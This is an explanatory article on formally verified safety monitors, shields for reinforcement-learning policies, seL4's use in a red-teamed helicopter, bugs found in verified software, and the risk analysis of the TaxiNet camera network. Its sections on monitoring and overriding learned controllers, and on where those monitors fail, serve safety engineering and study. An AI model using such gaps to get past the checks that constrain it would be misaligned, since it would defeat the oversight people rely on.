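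The researchers also reduced their dependence on KeYmaera X. They exported its proofs, which run to about 200,000 steps, and rechecked them with a separate program that they had proved correct in Isabelle. For the robot, this took 6.5 seconds. The trusted base is still considerable. The checker accepts the results of KeYmaera X's arithmetic solvers without proof, and the researchers translated the checker's definitions from Isabelle to HOL4 by hand. They also assume that the untrusted controller cannot access the monitor's memory.

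### The robot trials

The robot was a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive kit with two motors, a laser distance sensor and a Raspberry Pi computer. Its top speed is 25 cm/s, and its distance readings can be wrong by up to 3 cm. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 ms, mostly because of the sensor's software. At top speed, the rule therefore required 5.5 cm for another cycle of driving. The robot needs about 2.5 cm to stop, so the researchers built this margin into the measured distance so that the monitor could treat stopping as instantaneous.

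Bohrer and colleagues started the robot 75 cm from an obstacle and tried two untrusted controllers. A correct controller drove at a set speed and stopped in time without intervention from the monitor. A faulty one switched to top speed near the obstacle, and the monitor overrode it. The backup took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and stopped the robot about 2.6 cm away. The robot also stopped when the obstacle moved towards it, and followed when the obstacle moved away.

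In simulation, the researchers added large sensor disturbances and an obstacle programmed to drive at the robot. The monitor detected both as departures from the model. According to the paper's text, the backup then kept the simulated robot safe, but a caption for the same simulations mentions a collision caused by the environment. A collision would not contradict the proof, which no longer applied once the monitor's check had failed.

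The trials show that the monitor can run on cheap hardware without constantly interrupting a good controller, but they give little evidence about faster vehicles. A year later, several of the same researchers called this first test overly simplistic. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car that accelerates and steers. Their target property is that the car follows its planned path within a fixed tolerance and keeps to speed limits at the path's waypoints. They also proved that the car can always continue to its next waypoint, so the monitor cannot satisfy the safety property by leaving the car stuck. The proof assumes that the planner chooses a clear path, so avoiding collisions depends on the planner.

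The action check had a failure rate below 5% for every controller and course, but the world check failed much more often. On a rectangular course, one controller averaged 6.3 m/s and had a world-check failure rate of 8%, while a more aggressive version averaged 12.6 m/s and had a rate of 14%. A crude controller that switched abruptly between extremes was slower than both but had a rate of 37%. On a large clover-shaped course at 29.5 m/s, the rate was 66%. The researchers conclude that the model's assumptions hold in practice, with a trade-off against performance. That fairly describes the gentler drives, but on the clover-shaped course the proof did not apply most of the time.

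### A backup for the backup

Stopping is an easy backup for a small robot, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger, so its backup needs proved driving rules. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* combines Simplex with the RSS rules for the pull-over manoeuvre described earlier.

The study uses two backups. The first follows the goal-aware RSS rules, whose proof here assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, the second backup takes over and follows the original RSS rules. The researchers proved that, with this combination, the car arrives safely if the others keep a constant speed and otherwise at least avoids a collision. The proof of collision avoidance still assumes that nobody runs into the car from behind.

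If the monitor used the same distance for switching to the backup and for switching back, tiny changes could make the car alternate between controllers indefinitely. The study therefore requires a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away. To prove that the manoeuvre finishes, the study also describes versions that limit the number of switches or the time in which switching is allowed.

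The untrusted controller was a research prototype from Mazda that generates many short paths and chooses the one with the best score. There were no collisions in the simulations, and the car reached its stopping place whenever the other vehicles did not brake. In one run, a vehicle braked just as the car was accelerating to merge, so the car gave up the merge and braked in its own lane. It later resumed the same plan and pulled over. When the other vehicle braked for longer, the original gap was no longer usable, and the car merged behind the neighbouring vehicle instead of in front of it.

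These simulations test the software more than the theorem, because a collision would have pointed to a programming error or a false assumption. The simulated traffic also obeyed the weaker assumptions, so the simulations provide no evidence about how often real traffic does.

### Learning inside a proved envelope

A monitor can also protect a policy while it is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually prefers those that earn more reward, so it may have to crash to learn that crashing is bad. *Shielding* prevents this by blocking unsafe actions during training as well as afterwards.

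In 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer presented *justified speculative control*, an early version of this approach with full proofs. The learner may choose only actions inside a proved control envelope. For the braking vehicle, it could learn when acceleration is worthwhile but could never try accelerating where the 42.8 m rule forbids it. The guarantee therefore covers the untrained policy as well as the trained one.

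When the world check fails, the envelope's actions are no longer known to be safe, so there is less reason to insist on them. Fulton and Platzer let the learner try other actions in that case and reward it for returning to conditions that the model describes. This "speculation" may work better than a fixed backup, but it has no safety guarantee. They demonstrated the method on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, which is far from evidence about cars on the road.

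Later work has moved towards realistic driving tasks. *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* (Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues) models a ground vehicle that must reach a given place with a given heading and speed, and uses differential dynamic logic to reason about a neural network's control decisions. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021) checks both the long-term safety of a learned controller, by theorem proving, and its short-term safety, by calculating the states the vehicle could soon reach.

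A shield also needs an allowed action in every state that the policy can reach. Several requirements can together rule out every action, for example when one rule forbids a robot to turn left and another forbids it to turn right or stop. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check in advance that their shield can always find a permitted action. They report that in simulated navigation tasks the shield enforced the requirements without reducing the policy's success rate.

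### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best evidence from operational use comes from a system whose unproved controller is a human pilot. The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on F-16 fighters since 2014. A pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness, and a disoriented pilot can fly into the ground without noticing. Auto GCAS continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

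The timing follows the same logic as the braking rule. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s in a 30° dive loses 100 m of height every second. If it takes 1.5 s to roll level, it loses 150 m before the pull-up begins. During a 5 g pull-up, it follows a curve with a radius of about 1,000 m and loses roughly another 135 m. The recovery must therefore start at least 285 m above flat ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.

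In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn, and Auto GCAS pulled his aircraft out of the resulting dive. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving about ten pilots. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede the pilot" above avoiding a collision, partly because pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering with low flying.

Auto GCAS is stronger evidence for the architecture than for the value of proof. Its developers relied on simulation and flight tests, and apparently no one has published a machine-checked proof of the complete system. The rescues show that a simple backup can work in real emergencies. Estimating the system's reliability would also require knowing how often it failed to act and how often it acted unnecessarily.

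The 2021 edition of ASTM International's standard for such designs, ASTM F3269, describes how to use *run-time assurance*, the aviation term for this kind of monitoring, to keep aircraft with complex functions within safe limits. Developers can concentrate their strictest checks on the monitor and the backup instead of the complex function. A design can follow the standard without a mathematical proof.

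### Sensors, backups and the price of overrides

A monitor can only be as reliable as its measurements. The ground robot's laser sensor detects about 94% of obstacles. If it misses one and reports a clear path, the action check allows full speed. The world check also passes, because it fails only when the measured distance is too short. VeriPhy's proof and the 2019 study both assume exact readings. Engineers can widen the 2019 study's tolerance to cover errors of a known size, but that doesn't help when the sensor misses an obstacle entirely.

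The architecture also needs a backup that works from every state the monitor accepts, because the proof is impossible without one. A robot on a flat floor can stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and whether a car can stop safely on a motorway depends on what other drivers do.

Finally, overrides can hurt performance. Suppose the braking vehicle's policy always commands acceleration. At 20 m/s with 45 m left, the monitor allows this for one cycle, a tenth of a second, and the vehicle reaches 20.2 m/s. The monitor then forces it to brake for about a second, until its speed falls below about 15.5 m/s and the rule permits acceleration again. A less abrupt backup or a policy that learned to stay away from the limit would reduce this disruption, but each change to the backup or the envelope requires a new proof.

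## Verified software in use: a helicopter's kernel and the bugs found beside proofs

VeriPhy's proof assumes that the untrusted controller cannot access the monitor's memory. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, normally ensures this by controlling what memory and devices each program may use. But kernels have bugs, and an attacker who finds the right one can control the whole machine. seL4 is a small kernel, about 10,000 lines of C, that its developers have proved correct. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, the US military research agency DARPA paid engineers to rebuild a helicopter's software around seL4 and hired professional hackers to attack it.

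### What seL4's developers proved

The basic theorem is *functional correctness*, meaning that the C code behaves only in ways the kernel's formal specification allows. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved this in *seL4*, but they had to assume that the compiler was correct. For some processors, seL4's developers have since extended the proof to the machine code, so it no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

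Engineers who build on seL4 write a policy that lists which components may read, change or send messages to which others. If the system is suitably configured, further theorems guarantee that:

- no component ever gains more rights than the policy gives it,
- no component can change data that the policy doesn't let it change,
- no component can learn anything about another without permission, except through timing.

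Suppose component A's only right over component B is to send it messages. Even if an attacker has completely rewritten A, A can change only B's message buffer and B's state as a running program, not the rest of B's memory or anything else outside A.

### From isolated parts to a safe flight

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself, although it carries a safety pilot in tests. Its flight computer moves the controls, while its mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that DARPA's attackers, the Red Team, broke into the mission computer within an hour through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. They could have crashed the helicopter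 or sent it anywhere.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains the new design with a quadcopter that the programme used as a test vehicle. It has the same two-computer layout, and its mission computer has four target properties:

- Only authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer.
- Cryptographic keys do not leak.
- The flight computer receives no other messages.
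- Untrusted payload software, such as the camera's, cannot influence how the vehicle flies.

The layout of the software makes this reduction possible. One component handles all the cryptography, and only this component is connected to the driver that reaches the flight computer. The camera software runs inside its own copy of Linux and can only send messages to the cryptographic component. If the kernel keeps the components apart and the cryptographic component is correct, all four properties follow. Reviewers then need to check one component and a diagram of connections, whatever the camera software contains.

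This last step is an argument on paper. A running system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects, and a single wrong configuration entry could open a path that is not in the diagram. The researchers built a tool that generates the configuration together with a proof that it matches the diagram. They also proved that a precise model of the program that sets up the configuration at startup is correct. They did not prove this for the program's code, and no theorem covers the whole chain from the kernel to the aircraft.

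On the helicopter, Boeing's engineers rewrote the critical communication software in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors but doesn't ensure that a program does the right thing. The flight computer runs VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof. The engineers accepted this because the outside world can reach the flight computer only through the mission computer. They also chose not to require protection against an authorised operator ordering the helicopter to crash or an enemy jamming the radio.

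### What the attackers could and could not do

The Red Team received all the design documents, source code and binaries. For the flight test in Arizona in February 2017, it also had full administrator access to the camera's copy of Linux, as if it had already broken in. It tried two attacks during flight. In the first, a compromised device in the USB port used for flight data injected a virus, which was meant to spread through the mission software and disable the camera. In the second, malicious code in the camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace.

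Both attacks compromised some subsystems but failed to stop the helicopter from flying its course, and the safety pilot did not touch the controls. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the Red Team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and found no memory corruption or broken isolation in the verified components. Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, reports that hackers at the DEF CON security conference that August also failed to defeat the quadcopter's protection. DARPA (2025) claims that nobody has hacked the system yet, but this is hard to assess without knowing how many people have tried.

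The test was demanding, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The engineers changed the kernel, the layout, the programming language and the way commands were authenticated, and nobody attacked the same redesign on an ordinary kernel.

Isolation also doesn't stop a compromised component from sending false data through a permitted channel. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes how the camera can guide the helicopter. The camera locks onto a spot on the ground and calculates its coordinates, and the helicopter circles above that spot. An attacker who controls the camera software can send false coordinates without violating any theorem about seL4, so the mission software checks what it receives. Such a check can reject a position inside forbidden airspace, but probably not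 one that is plausible but wrong.

### What seL4's proofs assume

The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct | They handle entry to and exit from the kernel |
| The hardware works as modelled and nobody has tampered with it | A cosmic ray can change a value in memory |
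| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | The model leaves these out |
| About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in a correct state | The proof begins after startup |
| The conditions for the kernel's own use of memory are complete | People compiled this list, and the prover cannot tell whether something is missing |
| Devices with direct memory access do not misbehave | Such a device could overwrite the kernel |
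| Secrets can leak only through channels in the model | This is false, because timing is not in the model |

The last assumption affects only the theorem about secrets. seL4's developers acknowledge that it is false, so that theorem holds only for the channels in the model. The assumption about devices creates the most work for engineers. Either the driver for a device with direct memory access needs its own proof, or hardware must restrict which memory the device can reach.

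The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that the prover has checked this proof correctly. They consider errors in either very unlikely, and advise anyone worried about the proof to focus on what the table lists instead.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Few systems have had a Red Team, but researchers have searched others for bugs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data: IronFleet (34,000 lines), Verdi (54,000) and Chapar (20,000). They read the code and its documentation, checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others, and ran the software under simulated faults such as duplicated network packets and failed disk writes. The search took more than eight months and specifically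 included the protocols, the rules by which servers keep their copies consistent.

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Interface with unverified code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Proved protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interface code was typically a few hundred lines long. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. In one test, a client stored "NA" under a key and then replaced it with "Request". A second client saw the request and stored "Reply" under another key. The network then delivered the "NA" packet again, and the server restored the old value. A third client could read the reply but not the request it answered, an inconsistency that Chapar's theorem rules out.

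One bug in Verdi lost data because the server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps left neither. Another Verdi bug was the closest the study came to finding a failure in proved code. When a server came back more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

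The tool bugs were fewer but could have undermined the whole verification. When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build program missed the error message because it read the verifier's output only as far as the first message. It then reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover shipped with IronFleet did crash, because the package included incompatible libraries. Developers could therefore have seen a report of success when nothing had been proved.

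One specification bug is disputed. Users of such systems usually expect the servers to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet's servers did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness doesn't include this guarantee. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

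### A compression library under 105 million tests

lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than one gigabyte: if you compress the data and then decompress the result, you get the original back.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer tried to break the library in April 2026. He removed the theorems and documentation and gave the code to an AI agent, Claude, without revealing that it was verified. The agent used *fuzzing*, running the program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs to see whether any crashed it. After 105,823,818 executions in about 19 hours, it had found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it had found two bugs.

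The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this, and the flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

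The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no specification or proof. This code uses the content size recorded in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the file's actual length. The same check in lean-zip would have kept the oversized number from reaching the runtime, although other Lean programs would still have been exposed.

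The theorem could not have prevented either crash, because it covers only files that the library itself has compressed, and an attacker will send one that it hasn't. The theorem would also hold for a library that copies data without compressing it, though lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format. The lack of memory errors is partly due to the Lean language, which prevents most of them even if the programmer proves nothing. In its own assessment, Claude credited Lean's type system.

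### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen's cryptographic library libcrux mixes proved and unproved code. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that the library produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different computers. The cause was unverified code that stands in for a processor instruction on machines that lack it.

In February 2026 the consultancy Symbolic Software announced more bugs in Cryspen's libraries. Its list, in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), includes a message counter in a related library, hpke-rs, that returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library then reuses numbers that must be different for every message. With some ciphers, this lets an attacker read the text. Symbolic Software describes the bugs as plain programming errors that careful review would have caught, but it has a conflict of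 interest because it publishes a competing library.

Bhargavan (2026), a co-founder of Cryspen, answered in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the bugs were in unverified code and that nobody had yet found one in the verified code. He compared libcrux with HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. Over nine years, the older library's developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and its proofs. Bugs were more common in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany its 135,000 lines of generated code.

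Symbolic Software replied the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which reports three errors in the verified part ("CE Labs" is Cryspen). Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. One of these was a rounding error. To expand a 4-bit value x, ML-KEM calculates 3,329x/16 and rounds to the nearest whole number, which a program does by adding 8 before it divides by 16. The specification added 1,664, the right number for the reverse operation, so it turned 0 into 104. The running code was correct in both cases. The third error was a false lemma that values of up to 12 bits fit into a single bit.

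A false lemma could survive in a verified library if its proof was never checked. According to Symbolic Software, the build system accepts the slower proofs without checking them unless someone changes a setting, and no automated run changes it. Bhargavan contradicts this, writing that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code passes verification. Symbolic Software also argues that complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched a wrong definition. That can't be right for the rounding error, because the code was correct and the specification was wrong, so a real attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the mistake.

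By April 2026, *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) counted sixteen vulnerabilities in six Cryspen projects, including unverified wrappers, wrong specifications and false proofs. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that sides with the critics, reports an earlier count of thirteen, with nine in unverified code and four in verified code. It also quotes Bhargavan as conceding that "we did not do great with these advisories", meaning the warnings to users. Cryspen's February advisory for hpke-rs (2026) has a severity rating of "high".

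### Where the failures lay

The Fonseca study and the lean-zip test found 18 bugs in total, none of which contradicted a proved statement. Two were in specifications, four in verification tools or the language runtime, and twelve in unverified code next to the proved part. libcrux is a less clear case, because its false lemma was labeled as proved but hadn't been checked. HACL* shows that proved code can also be wrong because it matches a faulty specification.

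These counts are not failure rates. Fonseca and colleagues left out the operating system, the hardware and the core of the provers, so they could not have found bugs there.

Still, the results suggest that proofs work where people apply them. The same researchers counted 12 protocol bugs among 555 in a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because those systems are larger and do much more. They explain the difference by arguing that a proved component fails only if the code has a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools hides it, whereas one mistake is enough in unproved code.

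Two proof projects from 2026 found less to correct. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no new memory-safety holes in code that others had already tested heavily, only missing safety annotations and wrong documentation. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that the proof work uncovered a function that could overwrite part of its own output, but the developers had also found this bug by testing.

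Users, however, run the whole program. Nine of the eleven interface bugs crashed or froze servers meant to keep a service available, and the protocol's correctness did not protect users from these failures. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) makes the same complaint about cryptographic libraries, where a buyer may think "formally verified" covers everything in the package. Bhargavan accepts part of the criticism, and Cryspen has begun rewriting its documentation to state more exactly what it has proved.

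A proof can cover every input to a test program and still miss a bug in the library that program calls. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives the example of a library that reads data in pieces. Engineers proved that a small test program using the library never crashes on any input up to 64 MB. But the library limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the amount remaining. With 100 bytes of data, a first read of 64 bytes is fine, and a second runs 28 bytes past the end. The proof doesn't cover this bug because the test program never makes a second read.

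Much of this can be fixed without more proofs. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the unproved parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. One test gives the verifier a false statement and checks that it reports a failure.

### Verified systems in everyday use

The widest survey of such software is *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026). It gathered 65 candidates from the literature and a questionnaire, kept the 32 that were both formally verified and deployed, and confirmed that 21 of those were still active. The list includes seL4, HACL* and the Roissy airport shuttle described in the metro section.

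Huang and colleagues consider it settled that industry can use formal verification. The open questions are how large a system it can handle, what training it requires and what it costs. The effort in their table ranges from three person-months for CoCon, a system for managing scientific conferences, to 250 person-years for software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. seL4 took 31 person-years. The scope of the proofs also varies widely. seL4's developers proved full functional correctness and security, while the developers of the web browser Quark proved only security properties.

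The survey is good evidence that verified software can reach users, but weak evidence about how often it fails in use. It leaves out projects that were never deployed, and for closed-source commercial systems it relies on documents and interviews that often come from the developers.

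## Steering an aircraft by camera: a component with no written requirement

Some of the specifications in the previous section were wrong, but nobody has managed to write one at all for a neural network that works out positions from camera images. One such network is TaxiNet, which Boeing developed for an experimental system. It uses images of the taxiway ahead to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. An ordinary controller then steers left, right or straight on. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the distance estimates are wrong by 1.2 m on average and the angle estimates by 7.9°.

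The target properties are easy to write. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline to remain on the taxiway, and must never point more than 35° away from the centreline. But TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels as input, whereas the collision avoidance networks took heights and speeds.

### Why nobody can state the requirement in pixels

A natural specification would require the network to output 3 m left, within some tolerance, whenever the image shows the aircraft 3 m left of the centreline. It is hard to define which images show that. One image consists of 216,000 numbers from 0 to 255, so there are about 10^520,000 possible arrays. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that every such array is technically an image, but few make sense and nobody can describe which. A rule about a yellow line would have to allow for faded paint, puddles, shadows and tyre marks.

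*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives a simpler example, the handwritten digit four. People write it in so many ways that attempts to specify the right pixel combinations fail. Engineers train networks for such tasks because they cannot write the rule. If they could define "3 m left of the centreline" in pixels, they could program that definition directly and would hardly need the network.

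A specification in logic also needs terms such as "pedestrian", which an array of pixels doesn't supply, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes. *VERIFAI* (2019) calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

Researchers have therefore mostly verified properties that they can write down. Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, lists several, including robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not change the output much. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) explains that such properties are appealing because they don't require anyone to characterise a set of images. But proving them falls far short of proving safety, because a network that reports "on the centreline" for every image is perfectly robust and still useless for steering.

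Other approaches use a simulator or a second network to define the objects in the image. In *CAMUS*, a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when its settings include one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network to recognise stop signs. The property then relates the outputs of the two networks, for example by requiring the car to brake whenever the second one detects a sign. If both networks miss a sign covered in snow, the car drives past it and the property still holds. Replacing the second network with a model that matches images to written descriptions would make the specification easier to read, but someone would still have to validate that model.

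### Three assumptions behind the earlier proofs

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions that proofs about moving systems usually make and that real autonomous systems break:

1. The system already has the relevant facts about the world as numbers, at least within a known error.
2. The designers know what every vehicle or person involved might do in each state.
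3. The designers have a model of motion that predicts the effects of these actions accurately enough.

The braking example made all three assumptions, and its controller received the distance d directly. TaxiNet breaks the first assumption because the network has to estimate the aircraft's position. A learned controller would also break the second, but TaxiNet's controller follows written rules. The analyses below leave out all other traffic and use a very simple model of how the aircraft moves.

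Fulton and colleagues used a video game to try to repair the first assumption. Their program finds the important objects by comparing the image with stored pictures of them, and a proved rule then blocks unsafe moves. They concede that this doesn't show the comparison is reliable. They think correctness is hard to define for vision in general, but that some properties over time are not hard to define, such as that an object should not vanish between one frame and the next. For TaxiNet, one could require that the estimate never jump from 5 m left to 5 m right between two images. That requirement doesn't mention pixels, but a network that is consistently 5 m wrong would meet it.

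### Replacing the network with its error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid specifying the network at all. They treat the camera and the network as a single component that takes the aircraft's true position and returns an estimate, which is sometimes wrong. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the distance from the centreline into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and the heading into left, straight and right.
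2. Run the network on 11,108 images for which the true position is known, and count how often it reports each band.
3. Use these frequencies as the probabilities of each reading.
4. Combine them with the controller and a model of the aircraft's movement, and have a program called PRISM calculate the probability of breaking a limit within a given number of steps.

The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Its size does not depend on the size of the network, and PRISM needs less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The measured rates for the heading were:

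| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% | 2,101 |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

The errors are lopsided. When the aircraft is pointing right, one reading in nine is "left", which may make the controller turn the aircraft further right.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. With these rates and the matching ones for distance, there is a 27% chance that the controller turns right, usually because of a false "left". The aircraft is then in the next band, pointing right. There is a 20% chance that the controller now steers straight on, which takes the aircraft into the outermost band, and a 17% chance that it does so again and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The probability of this sequence is

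0.27 × 0.20 × 0.17 ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%, after only three decisions. The coarse bands make the network look worse than it is, because an estimate of 1.7 m counts as wrong when the true distance is 1.5 m. Even so, these rates are far too high for an aircraft with passengers.

The researchers also tried a guard that checks for patterns of activity inside the network that often accompany errors. It rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. On the rest, the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%, and the calculated risk fell. The system takes another image after a rejection, but aborts after ten rejections in a row. If each image had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, ten in a row would happen about three times in 100 million. But the next image shows almost the same scene, so whatever caused one rejection will often cause another.

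The measured frequencies are uncertain. None of the 398 images from the far left was read as "right", so the model gives that error a probability of zero, but a true error rate of up to about 0.75% would be consistent with that result. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second program, FACT, to calculate how this uncertainty affects the final risk, but it got no further than four steps in two hours. The analysis also assumes that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and that the aircraft will encounter the same distribution in service.

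### When misreadings come together

Suppose that three misreadings in a row make the aircraft leave the taxiway, and that the network misreads 1% of images. If the misreadings are independent, the probability that any three given readings are all wrong is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that the usual cause is glare from a low sun, which lasts for several images. After one misreading, the next is wrong with probability 0.9, and so is the one after that. The probability becomes

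0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081

which is about 8,000 times higher. At one image per second, three misreadings in a row would occur about every 20 minutes instead of every 12 days.

Engineers cannot distinguish these cases with an ordinary accuracy test, because if they shuffle the test images, they will measure a 1% error rate in both. They need images in the order an aircraft would take them, and from many separate journeys, because a thousand images of one glaring sunset are closer to one observation than to a thousand.

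The TaxiNet data contain an effect of this kind. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separated bright images from dark ones and found that the network got the heading right in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network classified the aircraft as pointing left more often (621 images) than it classified the heading correctly (499). The controller would turn right each time, and the error could repeat because the next image would also be dark.

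The researchers then calculated the risk that an aircraft would break either limit within 40 steps if it starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time.

| Light | Risk within 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark mixed at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row gives the result of the earlier method, which uses a single set of error rates for all the images. Its 30.7% is ten times the true figure for a journey in good light and not much more than half the true figure for one in the dark. Airport staff who saw only that number would have no reason to keep the aircraft parked at night.

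Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for journeys on which nobody knows in advance how the light will change. If the risk in every stretch of 20 steps is at most ε, and a condition on the aircraft's likely positions holds again after each stretch, the risk over k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

They could prove this with ε = 0.306 for any mixture of light and dark, so the limit reaches 97% after ten stretches. The rule is more useful where the system works well. For a simulated race car on straight track, they proved a risk of zero for any number of stretches, though only in a coarse model with measured error rates. They advise treating all these probabilities skeptically.

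Splitting the data by light removes one shared cause of errors. But within each lighting condition, the model still treats misreadings as independent once the aircraft's position band is known, so glare or a wet patch of concrete in the bright images could cause the same problem.

### Working backwards from the edge of the taxiway

An alternative is to work out which readings the aircraft can tolerate, whatever the camera sees. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this automatically, without using any images, by a form of the assume-guarantee reasoning from the first section.

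1. Check that the aircraft is safe when every reading is correct. If it isn't, the fault lies in the controller. TaxiNet's controller passed.
2. Allow the readings to be anything at all, and find every way in which the aircraft can break a limit.
3. Work backwards from there. If the aircraft is in a state where no later reading can prevent the failure, mark that state as unsafe too.
4. Hide the true position, which a monitor cannot observe. If a sequence of readings could leave the aircraft in several different states, count the sequence as unsafe if any of those states is.
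5. Delete the unsafe sequences.

The *weakest assumption* on the network's readings allows every sequence of readings that is certain to keep the modelled aircraft safe and rules out all others. A runtime monitor can compare the actual readings with this assumption and stop the aircraft before the controller acts on a forbidden reading.

When distance and heading are each divided into three bands, the model of the controller and the aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has seven. With 101 distance bands, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

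In the three-band version, a right turn from the centreline takes the aircraft into the right-hand band, pointing right. Going straight on would then take it off the taxiway, and turning right again would break the heading limit, so only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine possible readings make the controller turn left: "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". The monitor accepts all three and stops the aircraft for the other six. The first two are wrong but harmless, because they also lead to a left turn.

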